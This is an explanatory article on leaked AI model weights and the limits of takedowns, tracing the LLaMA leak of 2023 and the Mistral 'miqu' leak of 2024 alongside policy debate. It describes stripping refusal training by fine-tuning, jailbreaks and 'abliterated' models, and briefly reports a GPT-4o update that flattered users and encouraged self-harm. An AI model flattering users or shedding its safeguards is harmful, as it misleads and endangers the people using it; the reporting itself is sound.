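# Leaked AI model weights and the limits of enforcement after release

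## Model weights and how they leave a developer's hands

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. Developers store them as ordinary computer files, and anyone who has those files and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Some developers keep the files private and sell access to the model over the internet, while others publish the files. In two well-known cases, someone published weights that a company had meant only for a limited group. The first was Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, and the second was a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Nobody can be sure of recovering every copy, so governments and companies must work out what rules can still achieve after the weights have been published and which rules would have to apply earlier.

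### What the files contain and what it takes to run them

To run a language model, software splits the user's text into small units (tokens), turns each into a list of numbers, and combines those numbers with the model's weights through multiplication and addition, layer by layer, until it has a score for every token that might come next. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. During training, the developer's software runs the same calculation on a vast number of examples, measures how far each result is from the correct one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The finished weights encode what the model has learned. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, noted in its 2024 report on widely available weights that a model's architecture, its training procedure and the kinds of data it handles also affect its performance.

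Running a finished model takes much less than making one. Besides the weights, a user needs the code that defines the layers and their order, the table that turns text into tokens, and a machine with enough memory. The training data and training code are needed only to build the model again. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by an international group of experts, calls most public releases "open-weight" rather than "open source". Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with the code to run them but not the code that trained them.

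A model's size limits who can run it. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters (another word for weights). In the common 16-bit format, each parameter takes up two bytes, so the files total about 130 GB. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the total falls to about 33 GB, though real four-bit files are somewhat larger because they also hold the scaling factors that turn the short codes back into usable numbers. Over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, the 130 GB take a little under three hours to download, and the 33 GB about three quarters of an hour. The 16-bit version needs at least two data-centre graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each. The four-bit version can run on a desktop computer with 64 GB of memory, but it will answer slowly.

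Other models are far smaller or far larger. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found in *Beyond the Binary* that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, were about 400 times the size of others. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB even at four bits per parameter. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the risk of misuse of the largest open models lies mainly with well-resourced actors, because serving and adapting these models takes so much computing power and expertise. As NTIA pointed out, large or heavily used models are also more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a company can receive a takedown request asking it to remove a copy. No such company is involved when someone runs a small model on a private laptop.

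ChatGPT and Claude are hosted models, which means the weights stay on the provider's machines while users send requests and receive answers. The provider can screen both the requests and the answers, and can close accounts. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in 2026 that it had banned and reported accounts after people used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, contrasted that case with models that run on a user's own hardware, where such oversight is much harder.

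A provider can also change a hosted model for everybody at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which reached more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have issued a corrected version but could not have replaced the copies people already had.

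Anyone who has the files can also remove the safeguards. Filters that check requests and answers are separate programs, which a user can leave out. The model's tendency to refuse certain requests is encoded in the weights, but further training can remove it. Users also get around the safeguards on hosted models with "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and sometimes by adapting the model through the provider's own interface, as NTIA noted. However, the provider of a hosted model has a chance to notice and respond.

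### Four ways out

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access to a model, from models that no outsider can use to unrestricted releases of weights, data and code. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) places the critical boundary where the weights become publicly available. Weights can leave the developer through open release, gated release, a leak or theft. These routes differ in how much the developer decides and in what evidence remains.

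In an open release, the developer chooses to publish the weights openly for anyone to download. Individual copies are still hard to trace. A site such as Hugging Face can count downloads, but not show what people do with the files or to whom they pass them. Some developers release weights without even a download count. Mistral published its model Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023 through BitTorrent, where users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single party controls the supply. Most open releases carry a licence, and some licences forbid particular uses. Özcan and colleagues doubt that these terms bind anyone who intends to ignore them, and cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models although Meta's licence prohibited it.

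A gated release gives the weights only to approved applicants, usually under a licence. Here too the developer chooses to release the weights, and this route gives it the best records of who applied, who received the files, when, and on what terms. Casper and colleagues recommend limited access as a step before full release, since it lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and improve its safeguards while few people have the weights. But every approved applicant receives a complete, working copy, and the developer's records don't cover any later transfers.

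A leak happens when someone the developer has given access to the weights, such as an employee, a customer or an approved researcher, publishes them without permission. The LLaMA and Mistral cases were both leaks in this sense. A leak usually leaves a public trace, because somebody has to post the files where others will find them, but the post may not reveal who that was. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes methods for embedding a distinctive pattern in the weights of an individual model. A developer that gives each recipient a different pattern could in principle match a leaked file to the person who received it.

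In a theft, an intruder takes the files from the developer's systems, and the developer may not find out. The intrusion can leave entries in server logs, but a thief who wants the model for private use has good reason to keep the theft secret, and a company that discovers it may prefer not to disclose it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft by a rival state could erase years of technological lead, and that a criminal could strip the safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is weak reassurance, because a careful theft would leave little evidence. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

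News reports use the word "leak" more loosely. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covers a case from April 2026 in which outsiders reportedly got into a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its ability to find security flaws. The group reportedly used the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor, together with details from a data breach at another company (SiliconANGLE, 2026). These reports describe unauthorised use of a hosted model. Anthropic can respond to that by cancelling credentials and moving the model to another address, but neither step would work against someone who holds the weights.

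Distillation also falls outside the four routes. It means training one model on another's answers, which passes on some of the original's ability without transferring any files. It has become a political issue because US officials accuse Chinese laboratories of using it to copy American research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had considered sanctions in response. Because distillation produces new weights with their own training history, any rule about copies is harder to apply to it.

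### Why copies stop matching the original

Once people have the files, they start to change them, and the altered versions are called derivatives. Fine-tuning makes small changes to some or all of the weights by training the model further on a smaller set of new examples, for instance to teach it medical vocabulary or to stop it refusing requests. Casper and colleagues estimate that even where a model withstands thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

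Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values but a four-bit weight can take only 16, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest available value. This usually makes the model a little worse but much cheaper to run. Rounding also discards information, so nobody can recover the original file from the quantised one.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging the numbers at the same position in each. The merged model can show abilities from each of the originals, but its file is not identical to any of theirs. Neither merging nor quantisation needs new training data, so hobbyists can do both.

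The easiest way to recognise a file is by its hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing even one bit produces a completely different one. A site that has the hash of a leaked file can automatically block exact copies, but it will miss versions that someone has fine-tuned, quantised, merged or just converted to another file format.

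Better methods compare the models themselves. Researchers have reconstructed family trees of models from their weights alone and developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Casper and colleagues think such techniques could help to enforce licences. Developers can also plant a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the weights or an odd response to a secret prompt, but making watermarks survive later changes to the model remains an unsolved problem. These tools work only on models an investigator can access, which in practice means those on public sites or behind public services. That still leaves many models to check. CBS News found more than 8,000 on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", a label for versions that no longer refuse requests.

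### Acting after release and acting before it

Downstream enforcement is action taken after release against copies of a model and the people who share, hold or use them. Examples include a company asking a website to delete a leaked file and a court ordering a user to stop using it. Upstream control means rules that apply before anyone makes or runs a copy. These rules can cover developers (a duty to test a model before release), hardware (limits on who may buy advanced chips), the hosts that store and run models, or the networks that carry the files. Hosts can be involved in both, since deleting a copy after a complaint is downstream enforcement, while a duty to check every upload before it goes online would be upstream control.

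The choice between open and closed weights became urgent in the summer of 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. Google, Meta, Nvidia and many other companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that urged Washington not to prohibit open weights. The signatories conceded that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers' and that a few closed providers would become single points of failure. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign. He agreed that released weights can't be recalled and also rejected a ban, but he called for tighter control of chip sales to China, action against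 large-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted that wide access favours defenders, especially in biology, where an attack might be quick to prepare but a vaccine campaign takes years.

If nobody can recall copies of a model's weights, must controls come before release? If so, how much would they limit the research, competition and independence that open weights make possible?

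## The LLaMA leak of March 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. It published the code for running them but gave the weights only to approved applicants, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta said it would decide case by case and consider academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society. Each successful applicant got a link to download the complete files. After that, only the licence and the risk of being identified by Meta discouraged applicants from sharing them.

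Many people outside that group wanted the weights. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that LLaMA matched or beat much larger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, in benchmark tests, and described it after the leak as the most powerful language model available to the public. GPT-3 was available only as a hosted model.

### From 4chan to Meta's own GitHub page

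The weights became public about a week after the announcement, when a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts the post at about 9.45 pm Indian time on Thursday 2 March, or 4.15 pm UTC. CyberScoop dates it to Friday. Time zones don't explain the difference, because it was still Thursday morning on the American east coast. The start of the leak is therefore known only to within about a day.

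Llamanon posted the torrent in a long-running thread where 4chan users compared chatbots for role-playing. Because torrent users share files with one another, Llamanon could have gone offline once a few people had complete copies, and others could still have downloaded the weights.

Someone then posted the link on GitHub, where Meta had published LLaMA's code. Any GitHub user can propose a change to a project through a "pull request", which everyone can see even if the owner never accepts it. The pull request containing the link was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently" and placed the link beside Meta's application form. Analytics India Magazine interpreted it as mocking the application process. A second pull request offered another torrent with an alternative set of weights. Researchers who came to Meta's page to apply for access could now find the files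 there without applying.

By 4 March, people were running the model. gHacks' *Brace for impact* quoted a user who had downloaded the torrent and loaded the smallest version, which used about 22 GB of memory on his graphics card.

### The download link inside the torrent

The best account of the next two days comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who uses the name shawwn on GitHub. On 6 March he answered a reporter's questions for The Verge's article *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, and he published the transcript.

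Presser had started the torrent and saw that it would take more than 16 hours. While he waited, he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working download link in one of them. Meta had sent this personal link to the approved applicant, and the leaker had apparently included it in the torrent by mistake. Presser used it to download the weights directly from Meta's servers and was experimenting with the model about half an hour later.

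On the night of 4 to 5 March, Presser announced the link on Twitter and put a short download script in a GitHub repository called "llama-dl". Meta closed the link within about two hours, at around 2 am his time. It took him 90 minutes to copy the files to R2, Cloudflare's storage service, and point the script at the new location.

He chose R2 because Cloudflare did not charge for downloads from it. Most storage companies charge for every gigabyte downloaded. At five cents per gigabyte, for example, a thousand downloads of all four models would cost nearly $12,000. With R2, one person could distribute LLaMA worldwide for little more than the cost of storing it.

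The four models totaled 235,164,838,073 bytes, or about 235 GB. The speeds in the table are those Presser recorded in the repository and the interview, except the first, which is calculated from his estimate of 16 hours.

| Source of the files | Speed | Time for all four models |
|---|---|---|
| Torrent, when Presser first tried it | about 4 MB per second | more than 16 hours |
| Torrent, on 4 March | 11 MB per second | about 6 hours |
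| Meta's link, average speed | 120 MB per second | about 33 minutes |
| Meta's link, peak speed | 220 MB per second | about 18 minutes |
| Presser's copy on Cloudflare | 40 MB per second | 98 minutes |

The 18-minute figure is a best case, calculated as if the peak speed lasted throughout. The average speed comes from an early version of the repository's notes by shawwn (2023) and implies a time of 33 minutes, which fits his recollection of half an hour. The 98-minute figure was measured on a server in Chicago, and a home connection would usually have been much slower.

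Meta reacted quickly by most standards, but a user with a fast connection could have downloaded the full set three times in those two hours. Meta could close the link because it hosted the files on its own servers. It could not shut down the torrent, which kept working, and downloading from Presser's copy was soon faster than using the torrent.

The number of people who used these routes is unknown. Presser's announcement had more than 140,000 views by the time of the interview, and he guessed that thousands of people had downloaded the weights.

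He was proud of what he had done, which is a reason for some caution about his account, but the notes he wrote in the repository at the time give the same sequence of events. A technical detail also supports his claim about where the files came from. When he opened the torrent in a program that already had his download from Meta's link, the program began sharing at once. Torrent software compares hashes before it shares anything, so the two sets of files must have been identical. This also means that the torrent held Meta's genuine weights in all four sizes, although Analytics India Magazine mentioned only the smallest and the largest.

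### Meta's takedown requests

Meta did not publicly deny the leak or change its approach. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but said the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Guzman (2023) added in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* that Meta did not intend to give up its open approach to research.

Meanwhile, Meta was asking websites to delete copies. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, posted a staff notice saying that Meta had requested the removal of a user's LLaMA model as an unauthorised distribution, and he warned users against uploading the weights. Vice attributed the notice to GitHub, but the notice refers to a "published model", which fits Hugging Face better. *Runaway LLaMA* (2023) reported copies and takedown requests on both sites.

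The takedown requests cleared Hugging Face of copies only briefly, if at all. On 12 March, *Meta's LLaMA 4-bit chatbot guide for language model hackers and engineer* (cedrickchee, 2023) was directing readers to copies there and to several torrents. Another user, Neko-Institute-of-Science, uploaded the smallest model in Hugging Face's own file format as *LLaMA-7B-HF*. The page links to a torrent of all four sizes, whose name includes a date in early April, and recommends it to anyone who wants to spare Hugging Face the bandwidth. Deleting such a page would remove one copy and one link to the torrent, but the torrent would still work for everyone who had the link.

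On 20 March, about two weeks after Presser had set up the Cloudflare copy, Meta tried to have his repository taken down. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), sent to GitHub by a contractor called OpSec Online, Meta claimed copyright in LLaMA and asked GitHub to end access and act against the account holder. It also alleged that most or all of the repository's forks (copies that other users make in their own accounts) infringed in the same way. Because of that allegation, and because the network contained more than a hundred repositories, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 of them, including Presser's.

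"llama-dl" contained a script and some notes, not the weights, which were at Cloudflare and in the torrents. Disabling the 403 repositories therefore made the weights harder for newcomers to find but did not affect copies that people already had.

The takedown did not last. Under US copyright law, a user can answer a takedown with a counter-notice. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner has gone to court. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising reporting by Business Insider, stated that the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material. GitHub restored it, and Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action. The repository is readable again and still contains Presser's instructions. Because the dispute ended without a lawsuit,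 no court had to decide whether copyright covers model weights.

### Who leaked the weights, and why

The download link that Presser found in the torrent should also have let Meta identify the leaker. He thought Meta had probably generated a separate link for each approved applicant, so its staff would only have had to search their list for that link. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left in a unique identifier that Meta used to trace leaks. The magazine said the identifier was in the model itself, but it may well have meant the link.

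If they are right, Meta had an unusually good lead because the leaker was careless. A more careful person would have deleted the file with the link and shared only the weights. Presser's download from Meta matched the torrent exactly, so Meta probably had not marked the weights differently for each applicant, unless the link itself led to a marked copy. Without such marks, Meta could not have identified the leaker from the weights alone.

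Even a match would have identified only the applicant, who might have posted the torrent, passed the files to a friend who did, or lost control of an email account. Presser doubted that the leaker worked for Meta, because the link looked like one that outside researchers received. Meta has not publicly named anyone. It may have investigated privately, decided that a case against a researcher would look bad, or concluded that punishment would not bring back the files.

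The leaker's motive is just as uncertain. The leaker chose a role-playing thread, which suggests an enthusiast who wanted to share the model with other enthusiasts. The pull request on Meta's page shows impatience with the application form, though someone else may have written it. Neither the thread nor the pull request suggests that the leaker wanted money or intended sabotage.

Presser wrote in the repository's notes that individual hackers should be able to experiment with the same tools as professional researchers. He accepted that this might become dangerous within the next ten years but did not think it was dangerous yet. He also recalled the alarm over GPT-2, which OpenAI had at first held back in 2019, and pointed out that no widespread harm had followed. He admitted that using someone else's private link might be illegal, but he expected that Meta would not want to damage its reputation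 among researchers by pursuing people over a model it advertised as open. This prediction proved correct. A developer that depends on the goodwill of the people who copy its work has a reason not to sue them, even if it has the legal right to.

### From raw weights to working chatbots

The leaked model was disappointing at first. It had learned only to continue a text, so a user who asked it a question might get more questions instead of an answer. Many early users also thought its writing was poor. Presser blamed the settings in Meta's code for picking each new token from the model's scores. Nothing in them discouraged repetition, and the temperature, which controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, was too high. He added a penalty for repetition, lowered the temperature and limited the choice to the highest-scoring tokens, and on 7 March he pointed users to the improved code.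 His claim that LLaMA then came close to GPT-3 rested on his impressions, not on a test, but the episode shows that a leak of weights can lead to improvements that the developer did not make.

Other users worked on making the files smaller. cedrickchee's guide includes instructions from 9 March for running a four-bit version of LLaMA on graphics cards with as little as 6 GB of memory. By 11 March, nine days after the leak and nine days before Meta's notice to GitHub, a second, corrected torrent of four-bit weights was in circulation. These quantised copies no longer matched the hashes of Meta's files.

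Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, released llama.cpp on 10 March. The program runs LLaMA on an ordinary processor, without a powerful graphics card, and he showed it working on a laptop. Gerganov was not distributing anything of Meta's, since the program came without weights and its instructions told users to obtain them themselves. Volunteers improved it rapidly. Justine Tunney (2023) described a new way of loading the model that let the computer use the file directly from disk instead of first copying all of it into memory. This made the program start faster, but users had to convert their weights to a new format, which changed the files' hashes again. Tunney advised new users to request access from Meta, though the program could not check whether they had.

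Researchers at Stanford University released Alpaca on 13 March. They made it by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers generated with one of OpenAI's models. This trained it to respond to requests instead of continuing them, and the researchers put the total cost at less than $600. They published the examples, the training code and an online demonstration, but held back the weights. They took the demonstration offline about a week later because it gave false and offensive answers and was expensive to run. By then, other developers had used the published material to train their own versions, in one case within hours on a single consumer graphics card.

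A group led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, followed with Vicuna on 30 March. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, at a cost of about $300, and the resulting model could hold a longer conversation. They claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but they used another language model, GPT-4, as the judge and called the test unscientific.

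To respect Meta's licence, the group published Vicuna's weights as differences from LLaMA's. Users had to add each published number to the corresponding number in the original model, so the files were useless without the original. This would have been a sensible safeguard if only approved researchers had had LLaMA, but after the leak everyone else only had to download the leaked weights as well.

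The leak was responsible for only part of this. University researchers could apply to Meta for the weights, and they would probably have built something like Alpaca and Vicuna without the leak. Its main effect was to give the weights to thousands of hobbyists, most of whom would have had little hope of approval under Meta's criteria. Without the weights, they could not have tested llama.cpp, converted files or retrained models.

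### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June, three months after the leak, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, granted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they called the leak predictable and accused Meta of releasing LLaMA with hardly any assessment of what would happen if it spread.

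They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, how it had tried to prevent the weights from spreading, and what it had done since to track their use, including any takedown notices. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on its own servers, so that the weights would never leave the company. Zuckerberg had until 15 June to reply. They asked mostly about decisions Meta had made before the first download, and did not ask it to get the weights back.

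Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but told employees the same week that Meta remained committed to open science. Several experts and executives criticised the letter. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw it as a threat that could make companies abandon open models without any law being passed. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together was building an open reproduction of LLaMA's training data, argued that spammers had cheaper methods than language models. He had a commercial interest in the matter, but he had also helped build a widely used spam filter.

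Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, considered LLaMA too small and too weak to pose an unacceptable risk, and thought it was often better to regulate a technology's uses than its availability. He also doubted that LLaMA's release had made much difference, since a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had just released Falcon, an open model he considered better. But Falcon was not released until late May, so by this measure the leak made such a model public almost three months early. That is a short time for a legislature to act, but llama.cpp, Alpaca and Vicuna all appeared within it.

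In March, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told CyberScoop that Meta had tried to find a middle way with its gated release and had ended up in "the worst place of all", with a model that was still relatively closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was already observing in his newsletter that policy discussions were turning towards controlling the spread of models and the computers that train them. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it stood to gain from such limits.

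On 18 July, Meta released Llama 2, this time to anyone who accepted its licence. The new licence allowed commercial use but required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Fortune (2023) that businesses could now get a capable model from Meta "with no need to hunt down illicit models". He thought Meta wanted to become the default provider and make it harder for Google and OpenAI to compete on price.

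Beyond the timing, there is little evidence that the leak forced Meta to release Llama 2 more widely. Meta had favoured open research before the leak and had commercial reasons for a wider release. The leak may have made the decision easier by showing how much outside developers would do with the weights. It certainly made restricting access less attractive, since the restrictions on the first model had lasted about a week. Llama 2 had new weights and a new licence, so its release did not authorise the copies of the first model that people had downloaded in March, but it gave Meta much less reason to pursue those copies.

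### The search for harm

The senators wrote that LLaMA produced a message in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, which ChatGPT refused to write. They also wrote that LLaMA answered requests about self-harm and crime and gave antisemitic replies. These examples show that the model lacked safeguards, but they don't show that a fraudster had used it. The actual uses described in the letter were milder. People had generated profiles and automated conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had withdrawn its Alpaca demonstration. The senators called it "easy to imagine" that spammers and cybercriminals would adopt LLaMA, which suggests that they had no documented case.

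There is better evidence of hateful output. Vice's *People Used Facebook’s Leaked AI to Create a ‘Based’ Chatbot* described a bot on the chat service Discord that used racial slurs and ranked ethnic groups on request. GNET, a research network that studies extremists' use of technology, reported that 4chan users had adapted LLaMA to produce xenophobic text and had shared guides for doing the same. Meta's takedown requests did not stop this misuse, and customised models and screenshots continued to circulate. GNET also wrote that users bypassed built-in safety features, although the original LLaMA had few. None of these accounts links a leaked copy to an act of violence, a fraud or a cyberattack.

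That is some evidence against the worst fears of March 2023, at least for a model of LLaMA's abilities, but it can't establish that no serious harm occurred. A scam message does not show which model wrote it, and someone who runs a model at home leaves no records with a provider. Tracing harm to the leak became even harder in July, because a criminal with a Llama model might have obtained it legally. Meta was better placed than most to look for early cases, since it could examine scams on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The senators asked Meta for any findings on the use of LLaMA in fraud and spam against its users.

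## The Mistral leak of January 2024

Ten months after the LLaMA leak, an account called miqudev uploaded the language model "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face. It turned out to come from Mistral, a Paris company known for publishing its weights, though it did not publish all of them. In December 2023, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Mistral's best model, Mistral Medium, was available only as a hosted model.

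The history of the *miqu-1-70b* page shows that the account miqudev created it and added the first model file on 26 January 2024. VentureBeat dated the upload to about 28 January and reported that an anonymous user, possibly miqudev, posted a link on 4chan that day. The model had probably been online for two days before many people noticed it.

miqudev uploaded three quantised versions, labelled as two-, four- and five-bit, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB. At 16 bits per weight, a model of this size (69 billion parameters) would take up about 138 GB. The files were already in the format that llama.cpp uses, so people could run them immediately. With LLaMA, volunteers had needed about a week to produce small versions and the software to run them on a laptop.

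### How users identified the model

safesign's *miqu 70b*, a duplicate of the leaker's page, preserves the original description. It called the model the first in a "potential series" and told users to format their prompts as they would for Mistral's models. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

Other users compared the model's answers with those of Mistral Medium. On 30 January, a user named Teortaxes reported that the two models phrased their answers identically, even in Russian (post reproduced in Dataconomy, 2024). Teortaxes thought a prankster might have produced a model that knew the standard test puzzles, but not one that matched Mistral Medium's wording in a second language. The matching phrasing was good evidence of a connection, but it didn't prove that the weights had been copied, because a model trained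 on Mistral Medium's answers might also pick up its phrasing.

Some people suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model. According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, they pointed to the company's habit of releasing models without warning, as it had done with the Mixtral torrent a few weeks earlier.

On 31 January, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers. It had finished the main training about four months before the leak, on the day in September 2023 when it released its first public model, Mistral 7B.

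Mensch also wrote that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", although only selected customers had received it. *miqu-1-70b*, an issue of the Smol AI newsletter, called it a confirmed early version of Mistral Medium. The matching answers make this likely, but Mensch did not say that the model was Mistral Medium.

### What a watermark can prove

Mensch did not explain how Mistral's watermark worked. In a simple scheme, a developer could secretly choose 100 weights and move each one slightly up or down. To test a suspicious file, it would compare those weights with the unmarked original and count how many had moved in the chosen direction. In a file without the mark, about half would match by chance. The probability of 80 or more matching by chance is less than one in a billion, so the developer could identify its mark even if later changes had damaged some of it.

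If every copy carries the same watermark, a match shows only that the model came from the developer. A different watermark for each customer would also show whose copy leaked but, like Meta's download link, it would not show who uploaded the model. Mensch blamed an employee of a customer, so Mistral must have had other information, perhaps from the customer. Mistral may not have needed the watermark to identify the customer, since only a few had the model.

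Quantisation rounds a model's weights, which can erase a watermark made of small changes to them. In the Hugging Face discussion *Might consider attribution*, one user asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantising the model. Another replied that Mistral had already quantised the version it gave its partners, which fits Mensch's statement. If so, Mistral could have added the watermark after quantising the model or tested that it survived.

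A watermark doesn't stop anyone from copying or running a model. It is part of the weights, so it is copied with them, and ordinary software runs marked weights the same way as unmarked ones, without checking for permission. A watermark can discourage a leak only if the people with access know or suspect it is there and fear the consequences of being identified.

To use the mark as evidence, the developer may have to show a sceptical outsider which weights it changed, and anyone who learns that can remove the mark from other copies. Customers with differently marked copies could also compare them to find the changes. In Mistral's case, proof of origin soon became unnecessary because people who altered the model openly described it as a leak.

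### Conversions, fine-tunes and merges

By 30 January, a user called 152334H had converted the five-bit file back to a 16-bit format. According to Hugging Face's *added NOMERGE license*, this version produced roughly the same text as the five-bit file. The conversion only wrote the rounded numbers in a longer form, like writing 3.1 as 3.1000. But common training tools work with 16-bit files, so other people could now fine-tune the model easily.

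Undi and IkariDev released *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024), an experimental fine-tune of the leaked model, on 31 January, the day Mensch confirmed the leak. Senku-70B followed on 6 February, according to Backyard AI's *Senku Full 70B* (2024), which repackaged it for a chat app. In *Senku-70B-Full*, ShinojiResearch, the maker of Senku-70B, described training the model on one pass through SlimOrca, a public collection of instructions and answers. ShinojiResearch also published its changes separately from the leaked weights. Vicuna's developers had done something similar out of respect for Meta's licence, but ShinojiResearch recommended the smaller download to save bandwidth.

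Much of the excitement concerned EQ-Bench, a test in which a model reads a dialogue and estimates how strongly the characters feel various emotions. Smol AI reported a score of 84.5 out of 100 for the leaked model. ShinojiResearch reported 84.89 for Senku, then 85.09 after changing the format of the prompts, and claimed that Senku was the first open-weight model to beat GPT-4 on this test. Most of these early 2024 figures came from the models' own makers, and the differences are tiny. The new prompt format lowered Senku's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 77.18 to 71.04. On Hugging Face's general leaderboard, Senku averaged 75.44, slightly less than the 76.59 of the converted model it was based on.

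152334H later added a licence that allowed almost any use of the converted weights except merging them with others. This was odd, since 152334H had converted a leaked model without Mistral's permission. The licence was also difficult to enforce. A user in a Hugging Face discussion recalled 152334H admitting that it could not apply retroactively or stop people from merging copies they already had. Anyone else could also convert miqudev's files again.

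By April 2025, Hugging Face listed 102 derivatives of 152334H's converted version: 50 merges, 25 fine-tunes, 14 quantisations and 13 adapters (small sets of extra numbers that adjust a model). The count depends on uploaders naming the model they started from, so it leaves out undeclared copies and everything people kept on their own machines.

Some of these models were several steps removed from Mistral's file. Two engineering students, Louis Garcia and Matthieu Jollard, merged Senku with the converted leak to make *ECE-TW3-JRGL-V1* (2024), which scored 83.07 on EQ-Bench. They labelled it Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use, so a business that looked only at the label might not have realised that the model contained leaked weights. By contrast, wolfram credited Mistral and the leaker by name in *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*. To make this larger model, wolfram stacked overlapping groups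 of layers from the converted leak, increasing the number of layers from 80 to 120 without any new training.

These copies remained available long after the leak. wolfram's model was still on Hugging Face in August 2026. In June 2026, a commercial host, Featherless, listed 152334H's conversion, *miqu-1-70b-sf*. It also listed dchh88's *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5* (2026), which was uploaded that April and descended from a merge of February 2024. miqudev's original page still had all three files in April 2025, along with 985 likes. It was still online about a month later, when a listing on Hugging Face showed about 700 downloads a month.

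### "Might consider attribution"

Mensch responded to the leak on the model's page with a pull request titled "Might consider attribution", which proposed a change to the description. The leaker accepted it. The description grew from miqudev's original 491 bytes to about 8.5 kB. The later version, preserved in Hugging Face's *miqu 70b*, shows "Leaked from" above a large picture made of text characters, apparently Mistral's M-shaped logo. The picture accounts for the extra length, so Mensch very probably added it.

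More than a hundred comments followed. Many users praised Mistral for its good humour, and several asked it to publish the original 16-bit weights, arguing that there was little point in withholding them now that conversions existed. One angry commenter replied that the model was stolen, that Mistral had generously left it online, and that people were responding by demanding more.

Mistral does not appear to have asked for the model's removal. Mensch's public comment contained no such request, and neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder reported one. Hugging Face's *Arthur Mensch*, apparently from mid-2024, lists his discussions, and no thread title suggests a request. The files staying online is stronger evidence, since lawyers would probably not have used a discussion thread. When a company called Slingshot AI sent a copyright notice about another model, the Hugging Face employee pierric told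 the uploader in *Legal issue(s)* that the site had to remove access to the material. If Mistral had sent such a notice, miqudev could have kept the files online only by disputing it, which would have meant giving up anonymity. Mistral could still have made an informal request privately.

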